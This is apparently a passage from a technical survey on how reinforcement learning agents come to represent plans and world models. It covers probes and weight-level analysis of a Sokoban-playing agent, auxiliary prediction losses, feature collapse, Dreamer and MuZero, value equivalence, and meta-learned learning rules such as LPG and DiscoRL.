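To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns.

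| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Same, random pattern | Box rerouted | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between patterns. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can keep the agent from taking it. The probes' patterns still did much better, especially for the agent's own path.

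Another set of levels gives more convincing evidence, because there the edits improved the agent's play, which mere damage to the network is unlikely to do. In each level, a box stands near a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the corridor. The agent failed all of these levels unless the researchers first made it stand still for a few steps, which gave the network time for extra updates. Editing the plan so that the agent would enter the corridor or push the box out of the way often let it succeed without the wait.

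The extra time seems to help because the agent uses it to improve its plan. During a forced wait of five steps, or 15 updates, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behavior became steadily more accurate. Among 50 versions of the agent saved every million steps during early training, waiting increased the number of levels solved only in versions whose plans the probes could read well. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, because the benefit from waiting and the probes' accuracy both improve with training.

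The evidence for a plan in this agent thus reaches the third grade. It also meets the criteria of Li and colleagues, if one extends them from the present state of the world to its future. The plan is learned, because a linear probe can't decode it from the board. It is emergent, because the network outputs only its next move and a value. It is causal, because editing it changes the agent's behavior.

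### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the connection weights of another DRC agent, trained for 2 billion steps. The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number for every square. The researchers could read parts of the plan directly from 59 of them, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, high activity on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

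Small grids of weights, called kernels, determine how the activity at each square depends on neighboring squares. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, they build a plan as follows:

1. Boxes and targets activate the channels on squares next to them, which starts a route at each end.
2. Other kernels extend each route by a square or so at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
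3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from passing through them.
4. Negative activity at a dead end spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can form.
5. Where two routes would push the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested several of these steps by intervention. When they made the activity at a wall positive, the route was no longer erased and the plan ran straight through the wall. When they removed the connections between two directions, two equally good routes stayed active together. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 plan channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 11 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

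Step 2 requires the network to encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. This is part of a world model in the strict sense used in this report, and the agent learned it without a loss for predicting the next state. The agent had trained only on boards ten squares wide, yet it solved a level 40 squares wide after the researchers multiplied the strength of the extension kernels by 1.4, so this knowledge is not a lookup table. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained from different random weights.

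The activity along a route also works somewhat like a value, since it spreads back from targets and obstacles and decides between options. But it does not fade with distance, even though every step reduces the reward. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The network had learned a procedure that usually finds the route that loses less reward, without calculating the loss for either route.

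### What the probes miss and the design supplies

With direct access to the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could also check the probes. They tried to change the agent's action by editing either the channels or the patterns that probes had found. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86 percent of the time and editing the patterns worked 83 percent. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53 percent of the time and editing the patterns only 21 percent, because the probes had given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so the network may also represent things that nobody has thought to look for.

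Even a perfect record of the plan would contain much less than a general simulator. The probes' labels come from what the agent goes on to do, so a square it will never use is labeled "never", which gives no information about what would happen if it went there. A simulator would have to predict the result of any sequence of moves, including pointless ones. The extension kernels contain some of the necessary rules, but the network applies them to routes between boxes and targets. This resembles the partial world models that Khetarpal and colleagues describe.

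The network's design also supplied part of the structure. A DRC agent's memory has a place for every square of the board, and its kernels apply the same local rule everywhere, as the game does. Repeated updates let a route grow in stages. Reward determined the rule, but the design already made it easy to express. The blind agents' networks had no such built-in structure for their maps, though the evidence that the agents use those maps is weaker. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without a recurrent memory, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

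## Predictors that designers build into reinforcement learning agents

The Sokoban agents and the blind navigators had no loss for predicting what they would observe next, and needed hundreds of millions or even billions of training steps. Designers who want an agent to learn faster often train it to predict something besides its future reward.

### Why reward teaches slowly

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gets a reward only if it succeeds. Each episode ends in success or failure, so its result carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only when the two are equally likely. For an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is 0.08 bits per episode. An agent that never succeeds can't tell from its rewards which of its actions were better, because every episode earned the same reward.

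An agent that predicts its next observation has a training target at every step, even when reward is rare. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 20 tasks in small grid worlds, where each observation is 147 numbers and the only reward comes at the end. Over 100 steps, such an agent can check its predictions against 14,700 numbers. These carry far less than 14,700 bits of useful information, since many are easy to predict and many have nothing to do with the goal, but the prediction errors provide a gradient for training long before the agent first succeeds.

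In these tasks, agents that also predicted their next observation did best on average, and agents trained on reward alone did worst. Agents that predicted their own future features, the activations that the rest of the network uses, came in between. This method is described below. The reward-only agents' 128 features became more redundant during training.

### Two losses and one set of features

An agent with an auxiliary loss usually has an encoder, which turns observations into features, and two smaller networks, or heads, that both read those features. One head estimates value or chooses actions, and the other makes the extra prediction. If φ stands for the encoder's weights, ω for the weights of the reward head and ψ for those of the prediction head, the combined loss is

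L(φ, ω, ψ) = L_RL(φ, ω) + λ L_aux(φ, ψ)

The number λ sets how much the prediction counts. Each head learns only from its own term, but the encoder's gradient is the sum of two:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L_RL/∂φ + λ ∂L_aux/∂φ

Suppose that increasing one encoder weight would reduce the reward loss at a rate of 0.1 and the prediction loss at a rate of 0.4. With the prediction loss multiplied by λ = 0.5, the combined loss falls at a rate of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the weight changes three times as fast as it would from reward alone. But if the same increase would raise the prediction loss at a rate of 0.4, the combined loss rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. Training then decreases the weight, which raises the reward loss.

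The policy never uses the prediction head's output, so the designer can delete the head after training without changing what the agent does. Researchers therefore still call such agents model-free. Training the head can help the agent only by changing the features that the policy uses.

### Predicting pixels and rewards

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, made this approach popular with an agent called UNREAL. They started from an agent that learned a policy and a value estimate from images, and added three losses:

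- For pixel control, they divided the image into a grid of 400 cells. For each cell, the network estimated how much the pixels there would change in the future if the agent tried to change them as much as possible.
- For reward prediction, the network saw three recent frames and classified the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Half the examples came from moments with a reward, so the network met these much more often than the agent did.
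- For value replay, the network trained its value estimate again on stored experience.

The researchers tested UNREAL on 13 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, where it averaged 87 percent of an expert human's score. The agent without the extra losses averaged 54 percent, and UNREAL needed on average about a tenth as many steps to match that agent's best performance. The scores come from the best three runs in a search over training settings, and the speed comparison from the best five. Part of the gain comes from value replay, which mostly gets more learning out of the ordinary value loss rather than adding a prediction of the environment.

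On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler auxiliary losses. Predicting the immediate change in the pixels helped less than pixel control. Reconstructing the image sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary loss. They suspect that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image instead of cues for rewards, because the objects that give rewards are rarely visible.

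Researchers have since tried many other targets. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists, among others, whether an episode is about to end, the values of random features of the observation, and values over several time horizons.

### Predicting the agent's own features

One way to avoid spending features on irrelevant parts of the image is to predict future features instead of future pixels. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, trained an agent to do this as follows:

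1. The encoder turns the current image into features.
2. A transition model takes these features and the action the agent took, and predicts the features of the next image. It repeats this on its own output, up to five steps ahead.
3. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, computes features from the images that actually followed.
4. The loss is lower the more closely the predicted features point in the same direction as the real ones.

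Its gradient updates the main encoder and the transition model but not the target encoder. The target encoder's weights are either a copy of the main encoder's weights or a slowly moving average of them.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps in each, or just under two hours of play. A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches an expert human.

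| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| Predicts one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Matches two altered copies of the same image | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| No auxiliary loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |

The full method did best on both measures. Predicting one step ahead raised the mean but lowered the median. The researchers consider the median unreliable because a few games usually determine it. The third row suggests that most of the gain in the mean came from predicting the future, not just from having a second loss.

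### How features collapse

A network that predicts its own features can reduce its error to zero by making the features uninformative. Suppose each day is either wet or dry and has an 80 percent chance of matching the day before. An encoder represents a wet day as 1 and a dry day as −1. The best prediction of tomorrow's feature is 0.6 times today's, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The mean squared error of this prediction is 0.64. If the encoder shrinks the features to 0.5 and −0.5, the error drops to 0.16, although the forecast is no better. If it represents every day as 0, the error is zero and the feature contains no information.

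A value estimate doesn't have this problem, because its target includes the actual reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identified two conditions that together prevent collapse.

The first is a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the target as a fixed number. The encoder can then reduce the error only by making today's feature a better basis for prediction, not by moving tomorrow's feature closer to the prediction. In the weather example, the average target after a wet day is 0.6, the same as the prediction, so on average the update leaves the encoder unchanged. Without the stop-gradient, the same update would shrink both features toward zero.

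The second condition is that the predictor learns much faster than the encoder, so it is always close to the best one for the current features. Let Φ be a table with one row of features for each state, P the predictor and T the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy. The average prediction error in each state is E = ΦP − TΦ. If all states are equally common, the best predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features, so ΦᵀE = 0. With the stop-gradient, the features change in proportion to −EPᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀEPᵀ, which is also zero, so ΦᵀΦ never changes.

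ΦᵀΦ determines the length of each column of features and the angles between the columns. Features that start out different therefore can't shrink to nothing or merge into one. The proof applies to linear networks that learn in very small steps.

Under stronger assumptions, including that T is symmetric, Tang and colleagues also show that the method favors the eigenvectors of T with the largest absolute eigenvalues. These are the patterns that the current state predicts most reliably. One of them is always a constant, because it never changes. The other features must differ from it, so they capture something about how the environment changes. Training improves the features by this measure but may stop before reaching the best set. T also averages over the agent's actions, so these features need not amount to a world model.

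Experiments on larger networks mostly gave the same result. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the stop-gradient and the separate target encoder, the median Atari score fell from 0.415 to 0.278, lower than with no auxiliary loss. When they used an error that depends on the length of the features as well as their direction, the agent played only slightly better than random. Ni and colleagues counted the independent directions in the 50 features of agents controlling simulated walking robots. Without the stop-gradient, the number fell sharply, most for the robots with the largest observations, and the agents earned less reward.

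The theory treats a directly copied target encoder and a slowly moving average alike, so it doesn't explain why only the moving average kept the features from becoming redundant in the grid worlds. In Atari, direct copying worked best when the researchers also varied the images slightly. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that the reward loss also helps prevent collapse, because constant features would make it impossible to estimate value.

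### When prediction does not help

An auxiliary loss can only help if its target is relevant to the task. Suppose a forager can see clouds whose color changes predictably but has no effect on food. Ni and colleagues distinguished three kinds of features by how much information they must retain. Features that predict the next observation have to track the clouds. Features that predict only reward and their own next values can leave the clouds out, as can features that predict only the value of each action. Ni and colleagues proved that features of the first kind always meet the requirements for the second, and features of the second kind always meet the requirements for the third, but the reverse does not always hold.

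They then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of the walking robots. Agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own features. Agents trained on reward alone did worse than both, even though they had no reason to predict the noise. With a four-legged robot and 128 random numbers, every method did badly.

Distractions that follow a pattern can be worse than unlearnable noise of this kind, because a network can lower its prediction loss by learning them. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, added two copies of an unrelated game, played at random, to the observations in five simplified Atari games. No auxiliary loss gave a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

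Without distractions, predicting features was a better auxiliary loss than predicting observations in three of the five games. But when the researchers trained the encoder with the prediction loss alone, predicting observations gave much better features, and predicting features sometimes produced nothing useful.

Voelcker and colleagues explain this with a linear network that can represent only a few features. The features that best reconstruct the next observation may not include the ones that determine reward. When they don't, no balance between the prediction loss and the value loss gives accurate values. If the network predicts its own features instead, a solution with accurate values can satisfy both losses, although Voelcker and colleagues did not prove that training will find it. Without the value loss, nothing in training favors that solution.

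The exception was Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards of the five games. There, features trained only to predict observations did much better than features trained on both losses. When rewards are rare, the value loss may do more harm than good at first.

Later work has not produced a prediction target that always helps. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that feature prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined three auxiliary losses, for future features, the next observation and short-term reward. Their agent averaged 626 points out of 1,000 on 28 robot-control tasks, compared with 608 without the feature loss and 615 without the observation loss.

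The full agent passed the features it used for value through small extra layers before applying the feature loss, so the features had to support the prediction but did not themselves have to be easy to predict. When the researchers removed these layers, the average fell to 597, lower than without any feature loss. But on a measure that gives more weight to the hardest tasks, applying the loss directly still worked better than leaving it out.

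### Learning inside a generative model

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, goes beyond shaping features. It learns a generative model, which can produce possible futures, and trains its policy on those futures instead of only on real experience. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its memory h(t) summarizes the past, and its state z(t) adds what the agent has just observed. At each step:

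1. A recurrent network computes h(t) from the previous memory, state and action.
2. One network guesses z(t) from the memory alone, before seeing the new image.
3. The encoder computes z(t) from the memory and the new image.
4. Three other networks use h(t) and z(t) to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

The loss penalizes errors in the reward, the continuation and the image. It also penalizes the difference between the prediction in step 2 and the result in step 3, which trains the model to work without images. To simulate a future, the agent repeats steps 1 and 2, using its predictions in place of real states. The policy then learns from the predicted rewards.

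Because the model takes actions as input and predicts what follows, it is a world model in the strict sense, and its designers built it deliberately. It shares a weakness with other methods of predicting images. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) tested DreamerV3 with a complicated background that changed predictably with the agent's actions. The model's reconstructions of the agent's body became less distinct, and sometimes the background replaced the body entirely. Unpredictable backgrounds caused fewer problems.

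Hauri and Zenke removed the image loss and trained the model to predict features of the next image instead. In line with Tang and colleagues' analysis, they used a stop-gradient and a faster learning rate for the predictor. They tested the agent in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, for one million steps. The Crafter score gives extra credit for achievements that agents rarely reach.

| Training of the model | Crafter score |
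|---|---|
| Predicts features of the next image | 16.2% |
| Predicts the image (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Predicts features, but the reward loss does not shape the model | 12.7% |
| Predicts features, but without the loss that compares steps 2 and 3 | 6.3% |
| Predicts neither images nor features | 3.2% |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and DreamerV3 collected more total reward, 11.7 compared with 9.8. Predicting pixels is therefore unnecessary in this game, but predicting something about the next observation seems essential. The agent in the last row still learned to predict reward and to guess its own next state, but achieved very little. This is good evidence that reward prediction is too weak a signal to train such a model in one million steps, but it doesn't show whether reward prediction would be enough with far more experience.

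### Prediction without planning

An agent with a world model may do well because it plans with the model or because learning the model gives it useful features. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict its next features, its reward and the end of the episode, but never plans with these predictions. They compared it with Newt, which learns a world model and plans with it.

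With 10 million steps of experience, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks. When the researchers trained a single agent on 200 tasks at once, MR.Q learned faster at first, but the two methods reached similar final scores. MR.Q also adapted better to 28 new tasks, averaging a normalized score of 0.62 after 200,000 steps on each, compared with 0.55 for Newt.

These results show that an agent can do without planning on such tasks. They are weaker evidence that prediction makes the difference, because a simpler agent, with no encoder and no predictive losses, matched or beat Newt in all four groups where the researchers tried it. Comparing MR.Q with this simpler agent is a more relevant test of prediction, although it removes the encoder along with the losses. MR.Q did better in three of the four groups and about as well in the other. In two groups of tasks, the researchers also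 counted the dimensions needed to describe 95 percent of the variation in each agent's features. The count was 89 and 66 for MR.Q, and only 21 and 15 for the simpler agent.

### What prediction adds to an agent's knowledge

In 2020, Abhishek Das and colleagues tested what agents had learned, which scores alone don't show. The agents explored simulated rooms full of colored objects, and some were trained with a predictive loss as well as a reward. A separate network, called a probe, then learned to answer questions in simple English about the objects, using only the agent's memory. The researchers blocked the probe's gradients from reaching the agent, so training the probe didn't change the agent.

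A probe gave many more correct answers when it read from an agent trained to generate its future observations than when it read from an agent without a predictive loss. A different predictive loss, which only required the agent to tell real future observations from false ones, gave little improvement over having none. Which facts an agent stores therefore depends on the kind of prediction it is trained to make. A correct answer from a probe doesn't mean that the agent used the fact.

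Liu and colleagues found a similar division when they trained linear probes to read a simulated robot's posture from the agents' features. Agents that predicted their own features generally encoded the present posture more accurately, while those that predicted the next image generally did better on the posture that would follow an action.

In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2024) found that predictive losses made learning better and more stable, especially in networks with limited resources. They also compared changes in their network during learning with changes other researchers had recorded in animals. They matched the predictive part of the network to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, the encoder to the visual cortex, and the value network to the striatum, which is involved in learning from reward.

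They suggest that the hippocampus may improve what other regions learn, much as an auxiliary loss does. The resemblance makes this plausible but doesn't rule out other explanations. Hennig and colleagues' networks, which learned only to estimate value, also reproduced a pattern that researchers had recorded in the brain.

### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It learns a model without any loss for predicting observations or features. An encoder turns the current observation into an internal state. A second network takes this state and an action, and produces the next internal state and a predicted reward. A third network estimates the value of each internal state and suggests a policy for it.

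Before each move, MuZero tries out many sequences of actions in this model, a procedure called tree search. The search usually finds better moves than the suggested policy does, so its result can serve as a training target. For a sequence of actions that the agent really took, the loss adds up the errors in three predictions over several steps:

L = Σ over k of [error in reward(t+k) + error in value(t+k) + error in policy(t+k)]

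The network is trained to predict the real rewards, the returns that followed and the results of the search. No term in the loss compares an internal state with an observation, so the network can leave out anything that doesn't affect these three predictions.

This approach can require a lot of experience. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, leading agents of the time such as MuZero needed 10 to 50 years of game experience for each Atari game. Murphy notes that value and policy targets may not provide enough feedback when rewards are rare, and that designers therefore often add a loss for predicting future features. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, includes such a loss.

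### Value equivalence

In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a name to what a model like MuZero's has to get right. Suppose v assigns a value to every state. For a policy π, one step of looking ahead gives

(T_π v)(s) = Σ over a of π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they give the same result for every combination of a policy and a value function. The result is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

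For example, suppose a forager walks east from its nest. In one world, it always arrives at a pond, where it can expect 5 meals. In the other, it arrives with equal probability at a marsh with 2 meals or a grove with 8. Without discounting, walking east is worth 5 meals in both worlds. An agent that needs only this number can use a model of either world, even though a model of the first would be wrong about everything the forager sees in the second.

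Now suppose the forager is thirsty and only the pond has water. Walking east always leads to water in the first world and never does in the second, so the models are no longer equivalent. Each additional value function rules out more models. If the set includes, for every state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the policies together try every action, only models with the true transition probabilities remain. This resembles Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must encode those probabilities.

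The set of policies matters just as much. If the forager always walks east, a model can be wrong about what lies to the west and still be value equivalent. In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model became less accurate at evaluating a policy the more that policy differed from the ones that had collected the training data. This limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does, because the model may evaluate a better policy inaccurately. In practice, MuZero's suggested policy reduces the problem by steering the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more reliable.

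A designer could try to avoid this narrowness by having the agent learn predictive features that work for any reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that this approach has a limit. The paper studies methods that predict how often the agent will visit each combination of state and action in the future, with later visits counting for less. If M is the table of these predictions for one policy and r lists the rewards, the product Mr gives the values of all actions.

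To be exact for every reward, the features must have at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With a single policy, for example, a smaller set of features can only approximate M, with some directions missing. For a reward that lies entirely in a missing direction, the approximation predicts a value of zero for every action, although the true values are different. Doubling that reward doubles the error, so the error has no upper limit. In a realistic environment, any compact predictor must therefore be more accurate for some rewards than for others.

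MuZero comes closer than Dreamer to acquiring its model instrumentally, because all its training targets concern reward or how to obtain it. But its designers still supplied a network for computing the next state from the current state and an action, and trained it on rewards several steps ahead. The designers of the other agents explicitly trained them to make predictions. Removing a predictive loss often lowers an agent's scores, which shows that prediction can serve the outer objective. However, researchers chose which losses to keep, after trying targets that made agents worse. Some systems use an outer loop to make that choice.

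## Outer loops that select what to learn to predict

A system with an outer loop learns on two levels. In the inner loop, an agent adjusts its connections during its lifetime according to a learning rule. The outer loop compares the reward or fitness that different rules produce, and keeps or changes the rules accordingly.

Suppose one lineage of foragers inherits a rule that corrects errors in predicting food, and another inherits one that corrects errors in predicting the color of the clouds. Both may learn to predict well, but only the first eats better as a result, so selection favors the first rule. Each rule improves prediction during a forager's life, but the outer loop, selection, favors accurate prediction only as a means to fitness. Nolfi and colleagues' simulated foragers also learned to predict during their lives, but the researchers chose what they predicted.

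### Why a genome holds rules rather than connections

Evolution probably works on two levels in animals with large brains, because their genomes are too small to list every connection. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, which at two bits each can hold 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the target of each connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small for that list. The roundworm *C. elegans*, however, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections,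 and its genome has room to specify them all.

A large brain must therefore grow from compact rules, but these need not be rules for learning. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" wires a grid of any size without experience. Zador argues that most animal behavior is innate. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

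Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a small code can carry. They represented the genome as a small network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. They repeatedly trained the large network on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and restarted the large one from the reproduced weights.

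When the code was 322 times smaller than the large network it described, that network recognized 94 percent of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network. When the code was 1,038 times smaller, the network still recognized 79 percent. On a harder set of color images, the code gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. These results weaken the argument that a small genome makes learning during life necessary. However, the task was to classify images rather than to predict events, and the human brain would need far greater compression.

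Innate ability also helps at the start of life, when an animal that has to learn is vulnerable. In a simple model by Shuvaev and colleagues, an animal's chance of surviving each time step is 1 − α(1 − c), where c is how often it acts correctly and α is the chance that a mistake is fatal. If each time step is a day and α is 1 percent, an animal that acts correctly 98 percent of the time from birth has a 99 percent chance of surviving its first month. One that starts at 50 percent and improves steadily to 98 percent has about a 93 percent chance.

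Learning is worth this risk when the useful facts differ from one lifetime to the next. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. The hippocampus combines an innate tendency with learning. Its place cells, which become active when an animal is in a particular spot, appear the first time a young rat explores outside the nest. The tendency to form a map is therefore innate, but the map itself depends on where the rat has been. The genome may likewise supply a predictor's circuit and learning rule, while experience supplies its content.

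### Evolution and reinforcement learning compared

Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the signal is the number of offspring. The two processes differ in ways that affect what kind of predictor each can produce.

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Surviving offspring, one total per life | Reward, sometimes at every step |
| Timescale | Generations | Steps within one training run |
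| What it changes | The genome, with its rules for wiring and learning | The connection weights |
| What a new individual receives | The genome, but nothing its parents learned | A copy of all the weights, if the designers want one |

Reinforcement learning can store the layout of a particular house in an agent's weights, as it did for the blind navigators trained in only one house. Natural selection can hardly store the layout of a particular valley, because the information has to pass through the genome and would be useless to offspring that move away. Selection can store regularities that last for many generations, and rules for learning the rest.

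Zador points out that training an artificial network fills the roles of both evolution and lifetime learning, so a predictor in a trained agent could correspond to something an animal is born with or something it learns. To study the two levels separately, researchers have to build a system with two loops.

### Computing how a rule should change

Natural selection is limited to testing variations of a learning rule. When the inner loop's updates are differentiable, engineers can instead calculate a meta-gradient, which indicates how to change the rule so that the agent it trains earns more reward.

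Suppose a number η controls how strongly a rule trains the forager to predict food. One update improves θ, which measures how well the forager's memory tracks ripeness, by 0.1η. If each unit of θ is worth two extra meals, the effect of η on the number of meals J is

∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ × ∂θ/∂η = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2

The outer loop therefore increases η. Now suppose that η controls how strongly the rule trains the forager to predict clouds. If tracking clouds uses up memory and each unit loses the forager half a meal, the meta-gradient is −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05, and the outer loop reduces η. In both cases, the outer loop adjusts η without checking whether the forager's predictions are accurate.

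A prediction may affect behavior only after many updates, so the calculation has to run backward through a series of updates, and the computer has to store a copy of the agent for each one.

### Learning which questions to ask

*Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) used a meta-gradient to learn auxiliary losses instead of choosing them by hand. Its questions are general value functions, which predict the sum of a quantity other than reward, for example how many times the agent will pass a pond. A question network computes these quantities from the observations that follow each moment. The agent learns to predict their sums, and the meta-gradient changes the question network to improve the agent's performance on its main task.

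In the strictest test, the encoder learned only from these predictions. The policy and value estimate learned from reward but could not change the encoder's features. The agents learned the best possible policies in two small worlds, and in three Atari games they played about as well as an ordinary agent trained for 200 million frames. When the encoder learned from hand-designed questions instead, such as predicting the next reward or controlling pixels, the Atari agents learned almost nothing. The ordinary agent, whose encoder learned directly from the main task, learned faster than any of them.

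The features were useless with only one or two updates in the meta-gradient calculation. Performance generally improved up to 25 updates but was worse with 50, perhaps because the estimates became noisier.

On the ten Atari games where pixel control had helped most, the researchers tested agents whose encoder learned from both the main task and the discovered questions. These agents did much better than the ordinary agent in six games, slightly better in two and worse in two.

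### Outputs with no assigned meaning

Veeriah and colleagues let the outer loop choose what to predict, but every question still had the form of a value function. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed this restriction. Their agents output a policy and a list of 30 numbers, y, which add up to 1 and have no assigned meaning. A second network, called Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, serves as the learning rule:

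1. The agent acts for 20 steps.
2. LPG reads the record of those steps backward. For each step, it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y before and after the step. It does not receive the observations.
3. LPG outputs a number π̂, which determines how much to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action, and a target ŷ for the 30 numbers.
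4. The agent's weights θ change in the direction Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α ∇D(y‖ŷ), where D measures how far y is from its target and α sets how much that matters.
5. After several such updates, the meta-gradient changes LPG so that agents in many different environments earn more reward.

Changing y has no effect on the agent's actions until LPG starts using y to compute π̂. LPG could set the target for y at each step from that step's reward and the next step's y, as temporal difference learning does, but it doesn't have to. In principle, the 30 numbers in y could have kept changing forever.

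To find out what the numbers in y represented, the researchers fixed an agent's policy in a grid world and let LPG update only y. Some of the numbers became large near rewards, and then in neighboring squares, much as true values do. From two different random starting points, y settled on almost the same numbers. A small network could predict the true values from y nearly as accurately as from an ordinary value estimate. For values that give less weight to distant rewards, its predictions were much more accurate from y. The second comparison is uneven because 30 numbers can hold more information than one. It would have been fairer to compare y with several value estimates that used different discount factors.

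There is stronger evidence that choosing what to predict matters. The researchers also tested a version of the rule with an ordinary value function supplied, so the outer loop learned only how to update the policy. This version did much worse on the training environments than full LPG, which also beat a standard hand-designed algorithm on most of them. But full LPG was harder to train. Training became very unstable without penalties that kept y from becoming too certain and limited the size of the updates, or when all environments used the same fixed learning rates.

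The training environments were 15 simple tasks, mostly small grid worlds. LPG then trained agents to play Atari games. The agents exceeded human scores in 14 games, although the best hand-designed algorithms did better overall.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, scaled up this approach and called the result DiscoRL. A network again serves as the learning rule for a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient improves it. They discovered one version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, using those games and two more sets of environments, for a total of 103. According to a set of reading notes, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 had an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This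 is the average of the middle half of the scores, with human performance set to 1. Disco57 also trained agents well in environments not used for discovery.

Oh and colleagues found that the outputs without assigned meanings had come to carry information about the moderately near future, including large rewards and the policy's entropy, which measures how undecided the agent will be about its next action. An agent could use the information about rewards to anticipate an important moment. The information about entropy may help the rule identify situations in which the policy still has a lot to learn, though this is only a guess.

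DiscoRL's designers included an ordinary action-value estimate alongside the undefined outputs, whereas LPG had to rediscover value. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) lists value predictions among the DiscoRL rule's outputs. Having a value function from the start may explain why DiscoRL's undefined outputs encoded other things that were useful for learning, while LPG's became similar to a value function.

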